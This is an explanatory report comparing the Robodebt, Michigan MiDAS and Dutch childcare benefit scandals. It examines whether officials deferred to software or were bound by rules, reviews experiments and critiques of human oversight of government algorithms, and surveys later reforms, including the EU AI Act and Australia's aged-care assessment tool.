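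In his report, whose title translates as "No Power Play but Fair Play", the Ombudsman considered the treatment of these families disproportionately harsh. In 2013 he had already criticised the effects of debt recovery, and in 2015 the lack of attention to individual circumstances. Unlike his Australian counterpart, he recognised the injustice in the cases he examined. But he could not order the office to do anything, and Wiebes, the junior finance minister, at first denied that there was any sign of needless harm.

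The Dutch Council of State interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay their entire childcare allowance even if they had fallen only €300 short on their own share of the costs. A parent could therefore prove every fact in the case and still lose. Some lower courts, including one in Rotterdam in 2013, interpreted the law more leniently, but the Council of State overruled them.

These judgments did more damage than an individual lost appeal in Australia or Michigan, because one parent's lost appeal could strengthen the rule applied to all the others. One judgment had ended Weekers's plan to collect only the missing contributions, and the benefits office could now say that the highest court required a policy the office had chosen.

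In two judgments on 23 October 2019, the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the law gave the office some freedom over how much to reclaim, and that the consequences for the parent must not be out of proportion to the purpose of the decision. The relevant laws had not changed. This supports the view that judges could have protected parents earlier, though it does not prove that the court would have accepted the argument in 2012.

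The Council of State reviewed its role in the scandal in 2021. It acknowledged that for a long time it had not given parents the protection they could expect, and that it had not recognised the wider failures at the tax authority. It had focused on keeping its case law consistent and lost sight of how the decisions affected people. Its judges also noted that lower courts had offered little resistance. This is a weak excuse, since the Council had overruled the courts that did resist. The Council did accept that it should have paid more attention to the Rotterdam court.

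Judges in the Dutch cases may also have missed the wider pattern because they saw each case separately. Each file showed one parent with a missing receipt or an unpaid contribution. A judge reading it would not have learned that the benefits office had stopped payments to some 300 families at once, or that it had lost other parents' documents. An ombudsman could put these facts together, but only the court could make the office change its reading of the law.

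After the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, the Dutch government promised each affected parent a fixed payment of €30,000. Parents with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment, which took much longer. The fixed payment was far more than the A$1,750 available in Australia, although many Dutch parents had also faced much larger debts.

### How long correction took

The table shows how long each practice continued after an early warning from outside the agency. The warnings differ in kind, so the intervals are only roughly comparable.

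| Practice | Early warning from outside | End of the practice | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts based only on averaging, Australia | Public criticism, late 2016 | November 2019 | Almost three years |
| Automated fraud findings, Michigan | Judge blames MiDAS for a wrong finding, April 2014 | August 2015 | 16 months |
| All-or-nothing rule, Netherlands | Rotterdam court tries a milder approach, 2013 | October to December 2019 | About six years |

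The Dutch interval shrinks to a little over two years if it is counted from the Ombudsman's August 2017 report. The Australian interval is about the same if it is counted from the first tribunal decisions against averaging in March 2017, which the department saw but the public did not.

Michigan's figure makes the agency look better than it was, because its questionnaire could still lead to unfounded accusations in 2020. It is also unclear whether an outside warning caused the speed, since the agency's director credited her own staff.

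The delays mattered because each agency kept adding cases during them. More than three-quarters of the Australians with averaged debts received them after January 2017, when the problem was already public.

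## Whether officers deferred to the machine or had nothing left to decide

Appeals and inquiries came so late that most people depended on whoever first handled their case. Often no official did, and in other cases an official looked at the file and the result was still wrong. Those officials may have trusted the software too much, which is called automation bias. Or the rules, the workload and the reversed burden of proof may have determined the result whatever the official believed. An agency can try to correct misplaced trust with training and warnings, but neither will help an officer whose instructions are to raise a debt whenever the payslips are missing.

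### Five kinds of review compared

The table leaves out the Dutch group investigations, in which people and not the model chose the suspects.

| | Who selected the case | What the reviewer saw | What the reviewer could change | Time or volume | Targets | If the person stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt before February 2017 | Software | Usually no reviewer; officers saw entries the software could not accept | Those entries, or the debt if the person asked for a reassessment | About 20,000 letters a week | Managers counted reviews and savings | Software issued an averaged debt, until a pause from December 2016 |
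| Robodebt from February 2017 | Software | Tax office totals, job dates, declared income and any records sent in | The deadline, and the amount if pay records arrived | 8,000 cases of non-reply a week from May 2018 | Former staff described individual quotas; the department denied them | From 2018, at least two calls, then an averaged debt |
| MiDAS, software alone | Software | No reviewer | Nothing before an appeal | 40,195 findings later re-examined | None documented for staff | Fraud finding |
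| MiDAS, with staff | Software or an examiner | Wage records and the questionnaire, sometimes more | Varied; some staff may only have applied the software's decision tree | 22,589 findings later re-examined | None documented for staff | Fraud finding, if staff followed the decision tree |
| Dutch manual review | Risk model | The application and supporting papers, usually without the score | Could approve, reduce or stop the benefit, but not soften the all-or-nothing rule | About 93,000 applications in six and a half years | The office had to save €25 million a year | Official could stop the benefit, often without a reminder |

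Automation bias cannot explain the cases that no official examined. In the other cases, an official had a file to look at, but a person's failure to respond still counted against them.

The evidence is weakest on how much time officers had. Apart from the disputed quotas for Robodebt's contract staff, there are no figures for individual workloads, so claims that officials in Michigan or the Netherlands were too rushed to think are guesses.

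### How to tell misplaced trust from a fixed result

Automation bias can explain a wrong decision only if the official had evidence against the software's output, was free to act on that evidence and still followed the output. If an official doubted the output but issued the debt anyway, that is evidence that the official had nothing left to decide. It also helps to know what officials did without the software and whether their decisions changed when the agency changed the rule.

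A Swedish project shows what better evidence would look like. IFAU's *Prediction versus discretion* describes a plan to compare caseworkers at the public employment service with the algorithm that advises them. The service assigns jobseekers to caseworkers at random, so the researchers can separate the effect of the caseworker from that of the jobseeker. They also have the reasons caseworkers gave for departing from the algorithm's advice. The inquiries into the three scandals relied much more on testimony, and staff who had objected were probably more likely to come forward than staff who had believed the figures.

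Even so, the Australian evidence strongly suggests that officers were constrained by the rules rather than deferring to the software. Officers such as Craig Simpson saw errors in 2015 but could do nothing about them, and those who averaged income by hand that year had no automated debt to defer to. When the department changed its instructions in November 2019, officers had to act differently, whatever they thought of the software.

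Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, lists three legal faults in the scheme: averaging, the reversed burden of proof and the wrong standard of proof. An officer who followed the same instructions with a calculator would have broken the law in the same ways. Carney, who had rejected averaged debts as a tribunal member, also notes that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption that recipients had steady incomes.

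In Michigan, the rules again seem to explain more than examiners' trust in the system does, but the evidence is weaker. In 2017, when the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages, the wage record was often the same as before, and only the proof the agency required had changed. An examiner's name in the log does not show whether the examiner believed the result, and some examiners may never have formed an opinion.

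The Dutch case is the most mixed. The benefits office's 2024 study found almost the same share of recognised victims among the files the risk model selected as among other files. If officials had deferred to the model, they would likely have treated its selections more harshly, so the finding points to the strict rules rather than deference.

But officials had more freedom in deciding whom to mark for future checks, and after stopping a benefit they marked the model's selections much more often. Trust in the model would probably influence such a choice, though the two groups may also have differed in ways that justified the marks.

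The debt collectors who believed the "1x1" mark meant proven fraud come closest to the usual picture of misplaced trust. Enbergs and colleagues class this as a "mental model misalignment", a safety engineering term for when the people running a system misunderstand how it works. The collectors trusted the mark too much, but their mistake began with what the organisation had told them about it.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American systems, uses a simpler test, judging whether oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. This is useful when reviewers almost never disagree, since such a low rate should be investigated. But the test would miss the Dutch problem, because officials often approved applications the model had selected for review but could not excuse a missing receipt.

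The same comparison also records who is harmed when a system wrongly flags someone. In all three scandals, it was mainly the person flagged, who lost money or had to find old documents. Asking who is harmed would have exposed the danger sooner than counting rejected recommendations.

### Experiments with biased advice

Experiments can separate the effect of trust in a machine from the effect of rules, because researchers control what people see and leave them free to choose. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed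 sums and played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

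The professionals followed the two programs equally, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore reported algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program's advice, rather than automation bias.

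The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals favoured women when they decided alone, showed no such preference with the fair program, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic one. A biased program can therefore affect the overall result even if people often ignore it, because it only has to change some of the close decisions.

EU Policy Lab's (2025) summary of the experiment reported that overseers were just as likely to follow advice from either kind of program, and concluded that human oversight alone could not prevent discrimination. The professionals mostly did not obey the machine, and their own preferences contributed to the discrimination. The summary is fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they did obey.

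Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. This suggests a possibility between misplaced trust and a binding rule, in which an official knows that a result is wrong and has some room to object but sides with the employer. Former Robodebt contract staff described something similar in colleagues who needed the job and would send a doubtful file through.

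Other research has tested whether people accept advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, a tendency called selective adherence. In two experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no automation bias, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

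Selective adherence is a worrying possibility in the Dutch checks because officials could see an applicant's nationality and had wide freedom over which documents to request. The case files are not enough to determine whether it occurred.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. According to the headline, their choices mirrored the bias. But the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to reject the advice, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the European experiment. Following a recommendation in that situation is not quite automation bias, though it still affects the candidates who lose out.

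None of these experiments reproduces the position of a compliance officer. The participants had all the relevant information, no case involved an unanswered letter, and they could choose either applicant without breaking an instruction. But the results show that an official with complete freedom may still make biased decisions, so removing the harsh rules would not have guaranteed good ones.

### Green's case against oversight policies

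Many governments respond to fears about algorithms by requiring a person to check the results. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Others require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official also understands the software and weighs all the relevant information.

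Green argues that none of these works reliably. An agency can escape a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without thinking about it. A right to ask for human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can make the effort to use it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. He cites Fussey and Murray's research on a live facial recognition system in London, where police judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites evidence that American judges regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, often detaining them instead, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

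Better explanations, the obvious remedy for the Dutch model's unexplained scores, may not solve this either. Green reports studies in which explanations failed to improve people's decisions and sometimes made them trust a wrong recommendation more.

His second objection is that oversight policies give governments "a false sense of security". If people cannot catch the errors, promising human review makes a bad system easier to adopt and harder to criticise. He also expects blame for any harm to shift from the leaders who designed the system to the front-line staff who operate it.

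Robodebt after February 2017 illustrates the false security. The phone calls, extra staff and better website helped some people, but they also made a scheme with no proper legal basis look repaired.

The prediction about blame fits less well. Public inquiries and lawsuits in all three countries focused on ministers, senior officials, agencies and contractors. This may be partly because the agencies had excluded front-line staff from so many decisions that there was often no junior official to accuse. Junior staff might be blamed more easily when a named employee has to sign every finding, as in Michigan since August 2015.

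Green's evidence also fits some of the three systems better than others. Much of it concerns people judging uncertain predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The Dutch model made predictions of that sort, but officers did not need to predict better than a statistical model to see what was wrong with Robodebt's income averaging, and some did see it. Poor human judgement is therefore a weaker explanation for Robodebt than Green's general argument might suggest, though his point about false security fully applies.

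He does not recommend leaving decisions to software. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. In Australia, such a process might have revealed the department's 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts. But the Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, so someone outside the department would have had to check the paperwork.

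### Caseworkers who did better with an algorithm

The best reply to Green comes from child protection, where American agencies decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 4,681 cases in one US county. Social workers handled some cases as usual and in the others could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

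The workers met in teams of about five, looked at the new allegation and the family's history, and decided whether to send an investigator. They did not have to consult or follow the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available to them.

Children in the group with the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change on average. The workers sent investigators more often to children who were being harmed and less often to children in better health, while the agency investigated no more families overall. The workers also sent investigators to fewer Black children with low risk scores. The estimated gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant.

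The workers did not simply do what the score suggested. Grimon and Mills analysed their meeting notes and concluded that the score drew their attention to other information, such as changes in the family's circumstances. It helped most in complicated cases.

This is direct evidence that an algorithm can help experienced people, but less direct evidence that people can correct an algorithm. People made the decisions about every child in the trial, because relying on the score alone was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate the results of using only the score. They concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone, which is plausible but depends on their statistical model. Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues, is also one of the leaders of the research programme that included the trial.

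Green acknowledges another favourable result, from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of a similar tool's errors. He contrasts this with the larger body of research in which human corrections made matters worse.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 team meetings at a third agency, in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a tool of the same family. The meetings covered 207 reports, and the teams had access to the score for some of them. The researchers found only two instances in which caseworkers changed their decision because of a high score.

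The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said this was because the tool gave too much weight to old records and lacked context. They were not hostile to the tool. Eiermann and colleagues argue that this way of using the scores limits how much such a tool can change decisions, for better or worse.

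The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. A score can prompt a team to ask a better question without anyone saying they have changed their mind, and a transcript would not show that as deference to the score. The studies also covered different agencies and tools. But neither supports the idea that caseworkers automatically follow a score they are given.

The conditions in these agencies explain much of the contrast with the three scandals. The social workers knew what kind of information the score used and had information that it lacked. They could close a case without asking the family to prove anything. In Grimon and Mills's county, the teams closed about 70 per cent of reports this way, and many of those families never learned that anyone had reported them. A Robodebt officer could not close a case on the grounds that the evidence was too thin. The Dutch official could approve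 an application but did not know why the model had picked it.

### Whether more staff would have prevented the errors

Of the three scandals, Michigan's best fits the common explanation that governments replaced staff with software. The state planned MiDAS partly to cut staff, though it is unknown how many of those employees had investigated fraud. The Australian department avoided hiring additional officers, while the Dutch benefits office increased its staff.

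The Australian pilots of 2015 give a rough idea of what extra officers could have achieved under the same rule. Only about one case in five rested on anything besides the tax data. An officer with more time could have gone through the details with the people in those cases, but in the rest the officer would have had only a yearly total and no permission to ask the employer for more. Extra staff could also have phoned people who had not replied, as they did from 2018, but they would still have had to average the income of everyone they failed to reach.

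The department planned to check 783,000 cases in 2016–17, which would have taken almost 40 times as many officers under the old method. A shortage of staff therefore helps explain why it adopted averaging. Adding staff after that could not correct the debts, because the new officers had to use averaging too.

In Michigan, more time on the phone might have prevented some of the wrong findings that involved staff. But among those findings, most of the ones the agency explained relied on averaged wages, and an individual examiner probably could not refuse to treat an average as evidence that a claimant had lied.

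A phone call might have made more difference for the findings the software made alone, since many of the people affected had never seen the questionnaire. The examiner would also have needed permission to leave a case open or drop it if nobody answered.

Automation can also cause staff shortages. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* describes a system that increased application denials by 50 per cent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. An agency that cuts staff because it expects software to do their work may then lose the people who know how to correct the software's errors.

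The Dutch case is the clearest evidence against simply adding reviewers. The benefits office hired about 100 people for extra checks, and under the all-or-nothing rule each could find more small defects and stop more benefits. Parents would have gained more if the office had assigned those people to the objections it was postponing.

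## Rules since adopted or proposed to make human review real

Extra reviewers could not help people much while they still had instructions to raise the debt or stop the benefit. Lawmakers and regulators in the United States, Europe and Australia have since written or proposed rules about what a reviewer must check and may change. Some require only that a person take part, a standard that the Robodebt officers who averaged income by hand in 2015 would have met.

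### Verifying a computer match first

The United States had a stricter rule long before MiDAS. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires agencies to verify a computer match and let the person respond before cutting off benefits because of it. The article also cites Goldberg v. Kelly, a 1970 Supreme Court ruling that welfare recipients must get notice and a hearing before they lose their benefits.

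A duty like the one in the 1988 Act would have stopped most of Robodebt, because the department would have needed fortnightly pay records before it could raise a debt.

The Act covers matches that use federal records, so it may not have applied to Michigan's comparison of its own wage and benefit data. But the US Department of Labor took a similar position in 2015, telling Michigan that every fraud finding required a complete investigation. Michigan law now also requires an agency employee to examine the facts before the agency finds fraud.

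That duty would have required an employee to look at each finding that MiDAS made without human involvement. This would have helped little if the file held only a quarterly wage total and an unanswered questionnaire. The agency promised in 2017 to obtain weekly wage records, but examiners must also be free to drop a case when they have no evidence of intent.

The Contrarian argues that agencies get around such protections by "keeping the form and skipping the substance". They send a notice, but the reason in it is a code nobody can contest, and they allow an appeal only after the harm is done. The article offers little evidence about most of the agencies it criticises, but the description fits Michigan, which sent its questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used.

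Michigan is also replacing MiDAS. In 2022 it chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build the new system. In Texas, legal aid lawyers have blamed a Deloitte system for wrongly denying benefits to thousands of people, according to The Contrarian. Michigan's new system may be better, but examiners will still need to know what counts as proof of fraud.

In the Netherlands, a verification rule would have protected the parents in CAF 11, whose payments the benefits office decided to stop as a group. It would have done less for a parent whose file lacked a receipt, because an official could confirm that the receipt was missing and then reclaim the whole year's benefit.

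### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

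In the EU, this rule would have covered the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone and most debts from Robodebt's online system, though a government could have tried to pass a law authorising such decisions. It would not have covered Robodebt's interim version, because an officer did the averaging. The Dutch benefits office ran its risk model for about a year and a half after the rule took effect. Since an official decided each selected case, the office could argue that none was decided solely by automation.

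In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. Under SCHUFA's argument, the person would have had no one to turn to, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

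By the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, an examiner in Michigan who only worked through the software's decision tree would not have turned the result into a human decision. The judgment is harder to apply to the Dutch model. Officials often left the benefit unchanged, so the score did not dictate the amount. A lawyer could argue that selection was the decision, because new applicants received nothing during a check that might last months, but the judgment does not settle that point.

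The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what a reviewer needs. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits.

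The Dutch model would probably fall into this category, and its officials could hardly interpret a score they did not see. An explanation might have led them to ask better questions, but it would not have let them excuse a missing receipt. The duty to be aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers, warning participants that the program might lead them to discriminate did not stop it from affecting their choices.

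The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. Its preamble says the definition of AI should exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and both systems applied fixed rules. An agency could therefore issue debts by formula without any duties under the Act, even though it could face detailed duties for using a machine-learning model just to select files.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as benefits were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028.

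### The Dutch hardship clause and algorithm register

The Dutch changes that would have helped parents most were to the benefit rules rather than to software. The government ended the all-or-nothing rule in 2019, and parliament added the missing hardship clause in 2020. An official who finds a small gap in a family's paperwork can now reclaim a proportionate amount rather than the full benefit.

These changes would not have stopped the model from selecting poor single parents, or the tax authority from losing their documents.

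In December 2022 the government also launched a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. At launch, agencies had no general legal duty to publish there. A full entry for the risk model might have revealed the nationality indicator years before the data protection regulator obtained the scorecards. Outsiders would have gained the most, because an official reviewing a file needs to know why the model selected that particular applicant, and a general description cannot explain this.

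### Australia's unfinished framework

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 calls for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way to seek review. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* adds that agencies should explain in plain language on their websites that they use automation and how it works. The Commission also wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Recommendation 17.2 asks the government to consider a body that would monitor and audit automated decisions.

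If the department had published Robodebt's rules in 2016, a community lawyer could have seen that the system averaged annual income and questioned whether the Social Security Act allowed this. An auditor with access to the department's files might also have found its 2014 comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts. Neither publication nor an audit would have given a compliance officer the power to drop a case.

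The government accepted, or accepted in principle, all the Commission's recommendations in November 2023. By July 2026 it had only got as far as asking the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

In October 2025 the Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that are legally allowed to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four, including Services Australia, disclosed that they automate decisions. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it. One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically.

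Both statements may be true, since a fee calculator is not usually considered AI. The Commissioner therefore asked agencies to disclose every kind of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning. This would cover Robodebt, whose central calculation was simple division.

A more serious failure happened in the system that checks whether job seekers carry out required activities, such as looking for work. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that an official had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payment. Nobody built this step into the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that 9,642 job seekers lost payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024.

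iTnews's *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* explains how this happened. The officials who drafted the law had not meant to cause changes to the computer systems, and others wrongly assumed that they knew how the automation worked. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software had prevented staff from using their discretion and that staff had not tried to use it. External lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

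Many reformers want this kind of duty, but for two years it existed only in the statute. The agencies' quality checks did not detect the problem. A useful audit would have compared each legal step with the screen where an official was supposed to carry it out.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would create some of these checks. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) includes a machine-written summary, which the site warns may contain errors. According to this summary, the bill would prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, explain decisions to the people affected, and make sure a human could override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman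 audit the systems in it.

This bill would have hindered Robodebt more than the other Australian proposals would have. A risk assessment should have exposed the legal doubts about averaging, and an officer with real power to override the software could have cancelled a debt based only on a yearly total. The bill might have had less effect on the interim version of 2015. It is also unlikely to pass, because parliaments seldom pass bills without government sponsorship.

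The government has meanwhile proposed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. iTnews reports that the government's 2026 bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations". According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, these include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that this would automate decisions that normally depend on human judgement and make them harder to review.

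Critics also fear "robo-planning", described in Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, because the scheme is moving towards software that generates a person's budget after a needs assessment. The bill supports the claim that the government wants computers to exercise discretion, but the definition in the memorandum does not cover whether a planner could change a budget that the software got wrong.

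### Aged-care assessors who cannot change the result

Since November 2025, trained assessors in Australia have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) for older people who want government-funded help at home. An assessor visits or calls the person, asks about their health and circumstances, and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority.

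The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an error of one level can change a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000.

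The same article questions how the designers set the scores. Ideally they would have measured what care people with different needs received and whether it worked, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. Experts instead estimated how much support each set of answers called for. The tool also combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own margin of error.

SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that assessors still help to plan a person's support and approve some services, but only within the limits of the computed result. They cannot change the funding level or priority, even if they think the result is clinically wrong. They have far more information than a Robodebt officer with a yearly total, but no authority to act on it.

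The health department promised assessors in early guidance that they could override the Integrated Assessment Tool, but removed the override before the launch, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email headed "Dot points on override", which an official marked as highly important. The email is dated 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the tool became mandatory.

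#### The case for a fixed result

The department says that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This concern is reasonable, because two assessors can disagree about the same person, and experiments have found that people with complete freedom may bring their own biases to a choice. If one assessor routinely raised the funding level and another never did, an older person's care would depend on which of them did the assessment.

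UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says the department had not checked whether all the assessors had the clinical training the rules require. An override would be safer if the department checked their training first, made assessors record their reasons, and compared how often each assessor used it.

But a consistent method can give the same wrong answer to everyone with a particular condition. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. Assessors who could override the result might have corrected those cases one at a time, and their written reasons would have shown the department where its rules were failing.

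#### What the Ombudsman found

Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One of his ten recommendations, which the department only "noted", was to change the law so that assessors can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

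Anderson also found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He called the tool a "technological black box". Its rules were hard to examine because the department had not adequately explained them, not because they were too complex for people to follow. On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm, but Anderson thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

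The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Liao reports that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. Showing that people understand a question does not establish that their answers lead to the right amount of care.

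He did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody yet has an error rate. The best available figures come from requests for review. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so people won about six in ten of the cases decided on their merits. Another 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing, which leaves 65 outcomes unexplained.

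As with Michigan's appeals, people who ask for a review probably have better cases than those who do not. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate, fewer than one in a hundred people asked for a review. An older person who does not know how the tool reached its result may not realise there is anything to challenge.

#### Workarounds and the override bill

The government has added several ways to correct a result without giving assessors the final decision.

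| Route | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening an assessment | The assessor changes the answers and the algorithm runs again | The department gave details in August 2026 |
| Escalation | The assessor refers a complex case to the department | The government announced it in July 2026 |
| Review in exceptional circumstances | A further examination of some results | The government expects it to start in January 2027 |
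| Override by the assessor | The assessor replaces the result | The Ombudsman and a Senate committee recommend it |

Experts called the first of these a "workaround", according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. It works if the assessor made a mistake or left something out. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. If her assessor had failed to record a symptom, correcting the answers might have shortened the wait. If every answer was accurate and the algorithm gave too little weight to how quickly she would get worse, the assessor could change the result only by entering something untrue. Robodebt's income averaging had the same weakness, because the debt could be wrong even when the annual income was correct.

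Escalation could help in such cases by letting the assessor ask the department to look at a result that seems wrong. But Anderson doubted that this was enough, and Liao reports that the algorithm still ultimately determines funding. Each referral also takes time, which a person with a fast-moving illness may not have.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change the tool's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 the right to a reassessment if they believe the result was wrong. Liao says the bill is still before the Senate, but iTnews reported in July that the Senate had passed it and the lower house had not.

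Ruston and others have compared the tool to Robodebt. In both, an official can see a mistake and still has to let it stand. But the tool is not used to claim that anyone owes money, and its designers wrote the limits on assessors into the law. A court could stop Robodebt's debts because they were invalid under the Social Security Act, whereas parliament would probably have to change the aged-care rules to give assessors the power they lack.

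In late November 2026 an Australian Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides of the aged care algorithm, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. The committee also worried that a recent priority mechanism for people with complex needs was too inflexible at the point of assessment. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, says the committee blamed the automated scoring for severe delays in care.

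The tool cannot be the only cause of those delays. In October 2025, the month before the tool became mandatory, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, higher prices and the fees older people pay. An override would let an assessor correct the funding level or priority but would not shorten the queue for an assessment.

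The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.
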